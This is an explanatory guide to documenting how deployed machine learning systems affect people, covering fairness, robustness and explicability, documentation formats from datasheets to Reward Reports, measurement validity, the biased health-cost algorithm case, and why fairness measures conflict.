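# Documenting how deployed machine learning systems affect people: fairness, robustness, explicability, testing and monitoring

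## What a deployment document is and what it must show

A deployment document is an up-to-date record of how one machine learning system performs and affects people in the setting where an organisation uses it. Machine learning systems are programs that work from patterns found in data rather than rules written out by a programmer. Employers use them to shortlist job applicants, hospitals to flag patients, welfare agencies to check benefit claims, and companies to answer questions from the public. Its writer must report how accurate the system is, whether it treats groups of people fairly, whether it still works when conditions change, and whether a person can find out the reasons for a decision and challenge it.

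One example is the recruitment software that Eightfold, a US company, sells to employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. It scores each candidate from zero to five for fit with a given job. In January 2026 job seekers sued the company, alleging that it compiles reports on applicants and gives them no opportunity to correct inaccuracies (Bloomberg Law, *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). Eightfold denies wrongdoing, and its spokesperson said the tool uses only data that candidates chose to share or that customers supplied (Kulp, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*, 2026).

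The employer that buys this score needs to know whether high scorers do the job well, whether the tool screens out capable people from some groups, and who at Eightfold will answer when something looks wrong. A regulator needs evidence it can check about how often members of each group get through, what tests support those figures, and which company is responsible for what. A rejected applicant may not know a score exists. If they find out, they need to know what information went into it, whether that information was right, and who can change the result. A table of accuracy figures gives the employer some of this information but gives the applicant almost none of what they need.

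### Model, system and deployment

People often use "the AI" to mean a model, a system or a deployment. A model is the trained mathematical core, which takes an input, such as the text of a CV, and returns an output, such as a score. A system is the model and everything built around it, including the application form, the cut-off below which recruiters don't see a candidate, and the screen that displays the ranking. A deployment is a system in use at one organisation, with its own vacancies, applicants and recruiters, who may not have time to read past the first page of the ranking.

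An accuracy test of a model cannot catch problems that lie elsewhere in the system. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited makers of recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024 and published its findings in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). One company had tested the accuracy of its candidate search tool, but it had also guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names and profiles, and it gave recruiters a filter for removing whole groups from the results.

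Another provider had not formally measured accuracy before launch and relied on its tool being "at least better than random". The ICO noted in mitigation that the grades covered very limited areas and went to managers who were trained to treat them as indicative. It added that the same standard would usually fall short of the law if the software made recruitment decisions without a human. The same model could therefore need more evidence in one deployment than in another.

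Responsibility is divided in a similar way. The provider is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work (a company that builds a tool for itself is both). Affected people are those the system makes decisions about and anyone else its use reaches, such as a benefit claimant's children, whether or not they use it themselves. Most of the providers that the ICO audited had trained one central model on information from all their customers and supplied it to all of them in the same way. Such a provider knows the model well but knows little about any one workplace. The deployer sees the vacancies and the hires but often has to take the model on trust. Some providers had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters, usually under vague contracts.

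The same question is now before a US court. Workday, another seller of recruitment software, faces a proposed class action alleging discrimination against Black applicants, women and people over 40. In June 2026 a federal judge let most of the latest claims proceed, including the claim that the software can screen out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Workday replied that the claims are false, that it tests its products for harm to protected groups, and that its tools make no hiring decisions (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The court has scheduled a class-action hearing for March 2027 (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

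The facts are still in dispute, but the defence shows why every deployment document should state both what the software outputs and what the employer does with that output. If a recruiter reads only the first fifty names on a ranked list, the candidate in four-hundredth place misses out on the job even though nobody decided to reject them.

### Fairness, robustness and explicability

Measuring a system's errors means comparing its outputs with the ground truth, which is the correct answer or actual outcome. Forecasters can check a weather forecast the next day. Ground truth is much harder to get in hiring, because an employer learns how well people do the job only if it hires them. Developers therefore use a substitute, such as the judgements of past recruiters. A model that reproduces those judgements perfectly, including any prejudices in them, will get a perfect accuracy score, so readers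 need to know where the ground truth came from to interpret an accuracy figure. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites the case of Amazon, which abandoned an automated hiring system because it amplified the technology industry's gender biases.

Fairness concerns how benefits, burdens and errors fall across groups of people. Different measures of it can conflict. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and that the employer's ground truth labels 50 of the men and 25 of the women as qualified. Software that shortlists exactly those 75 people makes no errors about either group, but it selects men at twice the rate of women. To select 50% of each group, it would have to shortlist 25 women labelled as unqualified. Many of the providers in the ICO audit checked their tools with the "four-fifths rule", under which every group's selection rate must be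 at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The error-free software falls well short of this, because the rate for women is only 50% of the rate for men. The failed check might be a false alarm, or it might be a good reason to ask why so few women were labelled as qualified.

Robustness is how well a system performs when conditions differ from those in which developers built and tested it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) points out that face detection is often less accurate in poor light or humid air. The usual threat to robustness is distribution shift, a change in the cases a system receives or in how those cases relate to the right answer. A screening tool built on applications for office jobs receives new cases when a hospital starts using it to recruit nurses. The second kind of change is harder to notice. Kulp observes that candidates now use their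 own AI tools to write applications. If a fluent cover letter used to go with a strong candidate and no longer does, a model that learned the old connection will rank candidates less accurately, even though the letters look much the same.

Explicability means that people can understand a system's workings and decisions, and that someone is accountable for them. An applicant who learns that she scored two out of five because her file shows no forklift licence can send in the licence, but this helps her only if somebody has the authority to reopen her case. The ICO asks recruiters to make sure that candidates learn what personal information the software processes and the logic behind its outputs. It also asks providers to set out how staff should respond when candidates challenge those outputs.

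Explicability is no substitute for fairness, however, because a candidate can understand why a system turned her down even when the system is unfair. The plaintiffs in the Eightfold case rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 55-year-old law that lets people see and correct consumer reports about themselves. Pauline Kim, a professor of employment law, told Kulp that even if courts apply the law, the resulting transparency is "likely not enough to ensure the fairness of these systems".

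### Why accuracy figures are not enough

These three properties should be examined alongside performance, not afterwards as ethical extras, because the people who suffer from unfair or unexplained decisions did not choose the tool and cannot switch to another. An employer, by contrast, can see for itself that a tool is slow or useless and can change supplier. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, accept that high accuracy alone may be sufficient in some areas, but argue that credit applications, judicial decisions and medical recommendations require more.

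Wide use makes the problem worse. Surveys suggest that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to Insurance Journal. A recruiter who dislikes career breaks may keep an applicant from getting one job, but a widely sold model that penalizes them could keep that applicant from getting a job at every employer that buys it.

Social outcomes are different from technical metrics. A social outcome is a result in people's lives that the system may change, such as getting a job, a treatment or a benefit. A technical metric, such as accuracy or response time, measures the system's outputs but not their consequences. In hiring, a model might score and rank candidates, but a recruiter then reads all or part of the list before anyone is interviewed or offered a job. A new version of the model might raise accuracy from 80% to 85% by sorting the bottom of the list better. If recruiters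 read only the top twenty names, and those stay the same, nobody's prospects change. The deployer might also lower the cut-off score without changing the model or its ranking, and hundreds more people would be considered.

Even the choice of technical metrics can favour one party. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance. The operators may care most about a low false negative rate (few people missed), while the people being watched may care most about a low false positive rate (few people wrongly picked out). They recommend that developers list all the error rates and say which ones they prioritised.

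Technical metrics are still necessary. Developers can compute them quickly and cheaply, before any applicant is at risk. But they are evidence about social outcomes only under assumptions about what people do with the outputs, and a deployment document has to state those assumptions so that somebody can check them.

### From datasheets to system cards

Most formats for documenting machine learning date from 2018 or later. In March 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on those that come with every electronic component and give its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance.

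The researchers also tried the questions out on product teams at two large technology companies. Teams tended to avoid questions about legal and ethical matters when those had their own section, so the researchers removed the section and spread its questions across the stages of the work. They worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers, and advised against automating the process because it was partly meant to make dataset creators stop and think.

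FactSheets, which IBM researchers proposed in August 2018, shifted the focus of documentation from the data to the service that a customer buys. A service that transcribes speech and then translates it may chain several models together, and Arnold and colleagues warn that safe components can add up to an unsafe system. They modelled FactSheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer reports its own tests and vouches for its own product. Because a supplier that chooses its own metrics and test conditions may choose flattering ones, they wanted both standardised.

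An earlier version of the document grouped fairness, explainability and robustness to dataset shift (distribution shift) under safety. The version used in *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems* (Piorkowski, González and colleagues, 2020) had fifteen headings, with separate ones for bias, robustness, domain shift and explainability. The same researchers report that model developers at IBM found the descriptive parts difficult to write.

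A group at Google introduced model cards a few months after FactSheets. A model card is a one- or two-page record that accompanies a trained model. It covers the model's details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues' most important demand was that developers break results down by group and by combinations of groups.

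A failed lawsuit from 1976 illustrates the need to evaluate combinations of groups, such as Black women. Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white, and the Black factory workers were men. The court found no discrimination because it considered women and Black people separately, even though Black women had no chance of a job.

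Mitchell and colleagues give two example model cards. One covers a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. Its error rates across the whole test set are between 4% and 14%, but when it labels an older man as smiling, it is wrong far more often than it is for other groups. The other card covers a classifier for toxic comments. Version 1 did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that every release needs an updated card. They include affected people among the intended readers, because these people might use a card to pursue remedies. They also concede that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

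The Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, then tried to merge these proposals into one standard practice. Raji and Yang (2019) set out the plan in *ABOUT ML*. The resulting guidance, the *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, treats documentation as a process as well as a product and recommends starting it before anyone writes code. It also recommends that teams plan who will monitor the system after release, what performance they expect for each subgroup, and which events should trigger an update.

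In February 2022, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta, proposed system cards. These are meant for systems such as the ranking of posts on a social network, where many models feed into one another and no single model card explains the result. A system card has a diagram of the components, links to a model card for each, and a worked example whose input the reader can change. The paper leaves fairness, robustness and accountability for future work.

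Model cards and datasheets have become popular, with more than 2,000 citations each, but *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that the documents people write are often inconsistent or incomplete.

Even if these formats were filled in properly, they would leave a gap, because they mainly describe an object at the moment of release. Datasheets include questions about maintenance, and model cards should change with each new version, but those revisions are prompted by changes in the dataset or the model. In the earlier example of the screening tool, applicants have started writing their letters with AI. The data, the model and the system have not changed since release, so every statement about them in the cards remains true, but the shortlists get worse. The provider may be unable to tell, because the interviews, hires and complaints are all on the deployer's side.

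A deployment document therefore needs dated measurements from the period of use and contributions from the organisation that uses the system. Reward Reports, a later format, partly meet this need by treating documentation as a running log. The Partnership on AI found no consensus on which changes to a system merit an update to its documentation, and this is harder to decide when changes outside the software also count.

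## Deciding what the document covers and which outcomes to record

An organisation that wants to record how a system affects people should first decide what the document covers, list the people the system affects, and name the good it should do and the harm it could do. Only then should it choose a measure for each benefit and harm, because the figures the software already produces may have little to do with people's lives. It should also record how things stood without the system and what result would count as failure.

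A hypothetical county office pays housing benefit. It receives 2,000 new claims a month and has enough staff to check 200 of them by hand before paying. Caseworkers used to choose those 200 themselves. Now a model scores every claim for the chance of an overpayment, and caseworkers check the 200 with the highest scores. Each check delays the claimant's payment.

### Drawing the boundary

The office could document the model, the system built around it, or the whole process from claim to payment. The model is the easiest to document because its provider can test it on stored claims, repeat the test after each change and give every customer the same figures. A document about the system would also cover the cut-off of 200 and the screen on which caseworkers see the score, both of which affect who has to wait. Only a document about the whole process can record whether a family got its rent money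 on time, but it makes causes harder to separate, since payments may be late because of the model or because two caseworkers left in March.

Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, similarly distinguish evaluations that compare learning methods from evaluations that predict what will happen when people use a model. They point out that whether a model is good depends on its use, just as whether a glass is good depends on whether you want it for a toddler or for serving wine to your boss. They also read 200 papers from leading conferences on language and image processing. Among the 195 that evaluated a model, they found few that broke down the results and none that analysed fairness. An office that copies its measures from the research literature will miss much of what matters to claimants.

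The document should therefore usually cover the whole decision process, with the model's test results as one part. A provider that has no information beyond its own product can cover less, as long as it states the limits of what it knows. The office also has to decide how long to follow people. If it stops at the date of payment, it won't learn that some claimants fell behind on their rent while they waited.

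### Listing people, benefits and harms

The claimants whose claims the caseworkers check are the obvious people to list. A late payment also affects their children and landlords. Caseworkers may lose the discretion they had, and taxpayers gain if the office makes fewer mistakes. Some people may never claim because they have heard about the checks, and they will not appear in any of the office's data. The office can't follow everyone, but it should write down whom it has left out so that somebody can object.

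The document should state the intended benefit as a change in the world, such as "fewer wrong payments", rather than as "better targeting of checks", which describes only the software. The harms here include delay, debt, people giving up on valid claims, and needless checks that fall mostly on one group. A longer list of outcomes is less likely to leave something out, but it is also less likely to be read, and each outcome costs money to measure. For an office of this size, five or six outcomes, each with a person responsible for it, is a reasonable compromise.

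### Whether a measure captures what it stands for

The office can count the days between a claim and a payment, but it can't directly measure hardship, just as an employer can't directly measure how good someone is at a job. Social scientists call such abstract ideas constructs, and construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures a construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this vocabulary to machine learning and argued that many of the harms described in research on unfair software come directly from a mismatch between a construct and its measure.

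Even a measure of income can be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a UK benefit. The system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a one-month period starting when they submitted the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would get less benefit as a result. A reliability test, which checks that a measure gives the same answer when the thing it measures has not changed, would have exposed the fault. The developers needed only to move the start of the period and see whether the claimant's measured income changed.

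Validity is harder to establish, because a measure can give the same wrong result every time. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, and the examples in the table are theirs.

| Aspect of validity | What to check | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the figures look plausible? | An experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrest records leave out crimes that led to no arrest and include false arrests. |
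| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct by accident? | A measure of social position that matched gender perfectly would be suspect. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Black and White patients with equal predicted health costs were not equally healthy. |
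| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know about the construct? | Poorer people tend to have worse health, but wealthy students with low incomes do not fit the pattern. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Schools judged on test scores taught to the test. |

Validity is a matter of degree, so the document should give the evidence for and against each measure. Merely marking a measure as valid doesn't help a reader who doubts it. The same applies when a language model grades another model's answers, because those grades are also measurements. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine this practice.

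### When health costs stood in for health needs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that a measure that seemed sensible had directed help away from people who needed it. They studied commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who will benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. The software estimates need by predicting how much each patient's care will cost in the coming year. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

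The researchers obtained the scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The software did not use race as an input.

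The score predicted cost well. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

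Both findings can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have understated what Black patients needed. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal access to care and to Black patients' experience of the health system, including lower trust and doctors' biases.

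To gauge the size of the problem, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year that the score was meant to predict. A real model would not have that information, so even a better model could not be expected to reach 46.5%.

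In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the target. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all patients' active chronic conditions |
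|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of chosen patients who were Black. The chosen patients also accounted for about a quarter less of the total spending, which might be a drawback for an insurer hoping to cut costs.

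The doctors who made the final decisions had little effect on the share of Black patients enrolled, which was 19.2%. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions in each band would have given 26.9%. Readers of a document that covered only the model could have assumed that doctors were correcting its mistakes.

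The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This is strong evidence that the choice of target determines who gets offered help. The researchers did not follow patients enrolled under a new target, so the study cannot show that anyone became healthier. They also did not test whether the sickest patients benefit most. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure, because a person who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

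Other researchers have turned the lesson into routine checks. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question about whether the target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs or outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method for comparing possible targets on small samples. The researchers tried it on the same three targets with only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, so a team could make the comparison before building a full model. The choice of inputs also matters, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines it in the hospital case.

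### Recording a baseline and defining failure

A model's results are hard to interpret unless the office knows the results it was getting before. If caseworkers found an overpayment in 24 of every 200 claims they chose, and 200 claims picked at random would contain 12 overpayments, then a model that finds 20 does better than chance but worse than the caseworkers it replaced. The recruitment company in the ICO's audit relied on being better than random, which is the easier comparison.

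Old records are the easiest source for a baseline, but they may not cover rent arrears, and last year's claims may have been simpler. The office could instead let caseworkers keep choosing some of the claims after launch. It could then compare both methods on the same claims in the same months, but it would have to run two processes at once. Checking a few claims at random is the only way to learn how many errors the model misses, although it delays some people whom nobody suspects. The office should at least measure the old process for three months before launch, because it can't do so once caseworkers have stopped choosing claims.

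The office should also define failure before launch, because afterwards it will have a contract to defend and managers who argued for the purchase. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) cites US environmental impact statements, which date from a 1970 law, as a precedent. Agencies were supposed to use them to take account of a project's effects on people and the environment, but in practice the statements became justifications for those effects.

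A threshold has to allow for chance variation. Suppose the office treats fewer than 9 overpayments per 100 checks as failure, and the model is exactly as good as the caseworkers, who found 12 per 100. With 200 checks a month, the count would fall below 18 in about 8% of months, or roughly once a year. With 600 checks a quarter, it would fall below 54 in about 1% of quarters. The quarterly rule gives fewer false alarms, but a real failure can go on for up to three months before anyone has to act. For a harm such as eviction, the office should accept more false alarms and apply the threshold every month.

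Some thresholds will turn out to be badly chosen. The office can change them, provided it leaves each old figure in the document with the date and reason for the change.

### Reward Reports

Reward Reports have a place to record most of these decisions. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, designed the format for systems that learn by trial and error, which act, receive a numerical reward, and adjust their behaviour to increase it. They argue that the format also suits ordinary models that developers retrain on data from use, because someone has still decided what to optimise.

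The template has six parts:

- **System details** covers who runs the system, the dates on which it is active, and whom to contact.
- **Optimization intent** covers the goal in plain words, the metrics, and known ways in which similar systems have gone wrong. The writer also has to justify learning from data when a fixed rule might do.
- **Institutional interface** covers whose role the system takes over, whose interests count, whose interests the designers leave out, and how people can get an explanation or contest a decision.
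- **Implementation** covers how developers calculate the reward, when their measurements are valid, and how data from use feeds into retraining.
- **Evaluation** covers the tests, how far their results apply to real use, and the standards the system has to meet.
- **System maintenance** covers how often to revisit the report, which events force an earlier review, and a changelog.

The template's most useful idea is to separate performance metrics from oversight metrics. Performance metrics are the ones the software optimises or designers use to tune it. Oversight metrics are the ones people watch without optimising, and the writer has to explain why they are separate. One worked example describes a hypothetical system that guides self-driving cars near a motorway exit. It earns reward for keeping traffic close to 55 miles an hour and loses reward when cars follow too closely. The oversight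 metrics include the longest time any one vehicle spends in the area, which would reveal whether a few drivers hardly moved while the average speed improved. In the benefit office, overpayments found would be a performance metric and rent arrears an oversight metric.

Gilbert and colleagues also separate three kinds of feedback. In control feedback, the system responds to each case while its rule stays the same, as when a missing payslip raises a claim's score. In behaviour feedback, data from use changes the rule, as when the provider retrains the model on what the checks found. In exogenous feedback, the system changes the world around it. For example, landlords might stop letting to people on benefits because the checks make rent late. The paper's example is chatbots, which are already changing web search and several kinds of writing. Exogenous feedback is the hardest to foresee and a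 good reason to keep the boundary wide.

The main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve through user feedback. The researchers filled in the template with help from Meta's team, and the result is most useful for showing what was missing. Users reacted positively to only about 4% of the largest version's messages and flagged about 1% as off-topic, so the ratings showed little about what they thought of the rest. Users could vote a message down and comment on it, but had no other direct recourse. Meta had not published how often it would retrain the model or specified what would prompt a new report. The entries for measurement details and engineering tricks are blank, and there were no updates to log as of January 2023.

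The example also doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of metric. Its stated reward is to minimise safety risk, yet it lists the share of unsafe messages as an oversight metric, and it lists user ratings under both headings. If an oversight metric repeats the target, people can't use it to discover that the target is wrong.

Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why a series of model cards would not be enough. Successive updates can undo earlier efforts to reduce harm. Model cards do not record why designers chose a learning method, what they expected of it, or what evidence would prove them wrong. And customers often reach a model through an interface that stays the same while the provider changes the model behind it.

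This is a convincing case against writing a document once and filing it away, especially for an office whose model learns from its own checks, but a weaker one for a new format. A team could add its expectations to a model card and reissue the card every month, and in any format the writer can't record a silent change unless the provider discloses it. Reward Reports add a duty to return to earlier expectations and record whether they held. Mehta and colleagues, who include one of the format's designers, accept that it falls short of tracking key metrics over time. They propose using standard measures to sort users' comments and including the results in regular new editions.

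There is little evidence that organisations have adopted the format. Its designers published four examples, covering BlenderBot 3, a game-playing program, film recommendations and the hypothetical motorway system, and set up a public repository for contributions. No deployer kept any of the four as a record through years of use. Until such records exist, a deployer would do better to use the questions about oversight metrics and excluded interests than to adopt the whole template.

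### Who should choose the outcomes

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, argue that specifying a reward often amounts to a public policy decision. They want outside bodies, including regulators and civil society groups, to be able to examine that decision. The hospital software supports their argument, because the manufacturer's choice to predict cost suited whoever paid for the care better than it suited patients, though it looked like a technical choice. Jacobs and Wallach add that arguing about values in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people most likely to be affected to join in.

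A senior manager at the deployer should make the final decision, because the deployer can stop using the model or change the process around it. The provider should explain what the model can and cannot measure. Regulators can set a minimum, but they won't know about local conditions, such as a shortage of cheap flats in one county.

The best argument for involving affected people is that they know things the office does not. A claimant can explain that a ten-day delay matters little in one month and leads to an eviction notice in another. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, argue that such people are best placed to advise on hard ethical questions and historical context. They cite the statistician Kristian Lum, who invited people affected by bail decisions to speak at conferences for researchers who study the software involved. This led to closer collaboration,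 including a tutorial on pre-trial detention, but Kusner and Loftus do not show that it improved bail decisions.

One objection to consultation is the amount of work it requires. US agencies had to respond to every public comment on an environmental impact statement, which helped make their decision-making more open. But one statement from 2020 drew about 59,000 comments, and Mehta and colleagues observe that agencies rarely have the staff for work on that scale. The people who take part may also differ from those who don't, and claimants may disagree among themselves. Consultation can also become a way to share the blame for a decision already made.

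These are good reasons to keep the consultation small and start early. Before signing the contract, the office could pay a dozen claimants, including some who had given up on a claim, to comment on the list of harms and the thresholds. It should reply in writing to each change they propose. The manager should still sign the final list, so that claimants are not held responsible for a system they did not choose.

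### The finished entries

The table shows what the benefit office might write before launch. The figures are invented, and each covers one quarter. A panel of claimants might add rows like those on rent and withdrawn claims. If a figure crosses its threshold, the office's director has to review the system and sign a written decision.

| Outcome | Measure | Data source | Baseline | Threshold for failure | Person responsible |
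|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office stops wrong payments before they go out | Overpayments found in 600 checks | Caseworkers' results | 72 when caseworkers chose; 36 at random | Fewer than 54 | Head of claims checking |
| Eligible people get their money on time | Share of correct claims paid after more than 21 days | Payment records | 8% | Above 10% | Payments manager |
| Checks do not push people into debt | Share of checked claimants with correct claims who are behind on rent 60 days later | Telephone survey of 300 people | 12% | Above 16% | Tenancy support manager |
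| Eligible people do not give up | Share of checked claimants who withdraw | Claim records, plus calls to 20 people to ask why | 4% | Above 6% | Claimant services manager |
| Needless checks do not fall mainly on one group | Share of disabled people's correct claims that get checked, divided by the share for other claimants | Claim records and a voluntary survey | 1.2 | Above 1.5 | Equality officer |
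| The office corrects its mistakes quickly | Median days from a challenge to a final answer | Appeals log | 24 days | Above 30 days | Appeals manager |

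## Recording fairness

The benefit office plans to compare how often it needlessly checks correct claims from disabled people and from everyone else. The comparison is of little use alone, so the entry should also state the groups, the stage of the process, the number of people behind it, the uncertainty, and the reason for choosing this measure over others. The table uses invented figures to show what the office might write after one quarter.

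| What to record | What the office might write |
|---|---|
| Groups | Claimants who report a disability, compared with all other claimants |
| Measure | Share of each group's correct claims that caseworkers check |
| Stage | From receipt of a claim to the decision to check it |
| Result and sample | 122 of 1,186 claims (10.3%) against 406 of 4,742 (8.6%), a ratio of 1.2 |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the ratio: 0.99 to 1.46 |
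| Reason | A needless check can make a claimant late with the rent |

A 95% interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. Here, disabled people may face anywhere from no extra checks to nearly 50% more. The office has to assume that the claims it never checked were correct. Random checks find errors in only 6% of claims, so this assumption makes little difference here, but it would matter more if errors were common.

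### The main measures

Most fairness measures are calculated from four counts for each group. Suppose a tool flags people who may have a condition. True positives (TP) are people it flags correctly, and false positives (FP) are people it flags wrongly. False negatives (FN) are people with the condition whom it misses, and true negatives (TN) are people it correctly does not flag.

| Measure | Formula for each group | Name for equality between groups |
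|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone in the group | Statistical parity or demographic parity |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | Equalized odds, if the false negative rates are equal too |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | Equalized odds, if the false positive rates are equal too |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | Predictive parity |

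The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of a reference group, usually the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning. An employer can calculate the ratio without ground truth, which the other measures require, because it does not depend on who deserved to be selected.

A ratio can also make a large difference look small. If an employer rejects 2% of men and 4% of women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.98, but it rejects women twice as often. The document should therefore give both groups' rates as well as the ratio.

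### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a hospital tool flags patients who may have an illness, so that doctors can order a scan. In each of two groups, it flags 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones, so its error rates are the same for both groups. But the illness is more common in one group, so the groups have different base rates.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
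| Ill patients | 500 | 200 |
| Ill patients flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

A flag is right 80% of the time in group A but only 50% of the time in group B, because group B has fewer ill patients to find and more healthy patients to flag by mistake. The selection-rate ratio is 0.64, so the tool also fails the four-fifths rule.

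Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the connection as an equation, in which p is the base rate:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the hospital wants 80% of flags to be correct and 80% of ill patients to be flagged in each group. For group A, the equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B, it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Healthy patients in group A would be four times as likely to have a needless scan as those in group B. The hospital can equalise either the error rates or the predictive value between the groups, but not both.

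This problem became widely known through COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black people high risk almost twice as often as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for both groups.

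Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County in Florida and found that both sides were describing the data correctly. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. With those base rates, a tool that had the same predictive value for both groups and missed the same share of reoffenders in each would have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which raised the ratio further. Neither side's measure would reveal a fault in the base rates, for example if police arrested one group more readily for the same conduct.

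Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They set three requirements. Scores should be calibrated, meaning that if a tool gives some people a 30% risk, 30% of them in each group should turn out to have the condition. People with the condition should get the same average score in each group, and so should people without it. Scores can meet all three requirements only if they predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof applies to scores from any source, so the hospital couldn't avoid the conflict by replacing the tool with doctors' estimates.

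When base rates differ between groups, equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration each conflict with the other two, according to the review of earlier results in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026).

### When the conflict matters

These proofs concern exact equality, which few organisations need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) counts the combinations of error rates and predictive values that are possible when each may differ by a few percentage points between groups. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations satisfy all three measures as long as the base rates differ by less than 20 points.

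The hospital's base rates differ by 30 points, but a better tool could still come close. If it still found 80% of ill patients but wrongly flagged only 6.7% of healthy patients in group A and 1.7% in group B, 92% of its flags would be right in both groups. This fits a second theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, which shows that a tool can approximately meet their conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. How near they must be depends on how much inequality people will accept.

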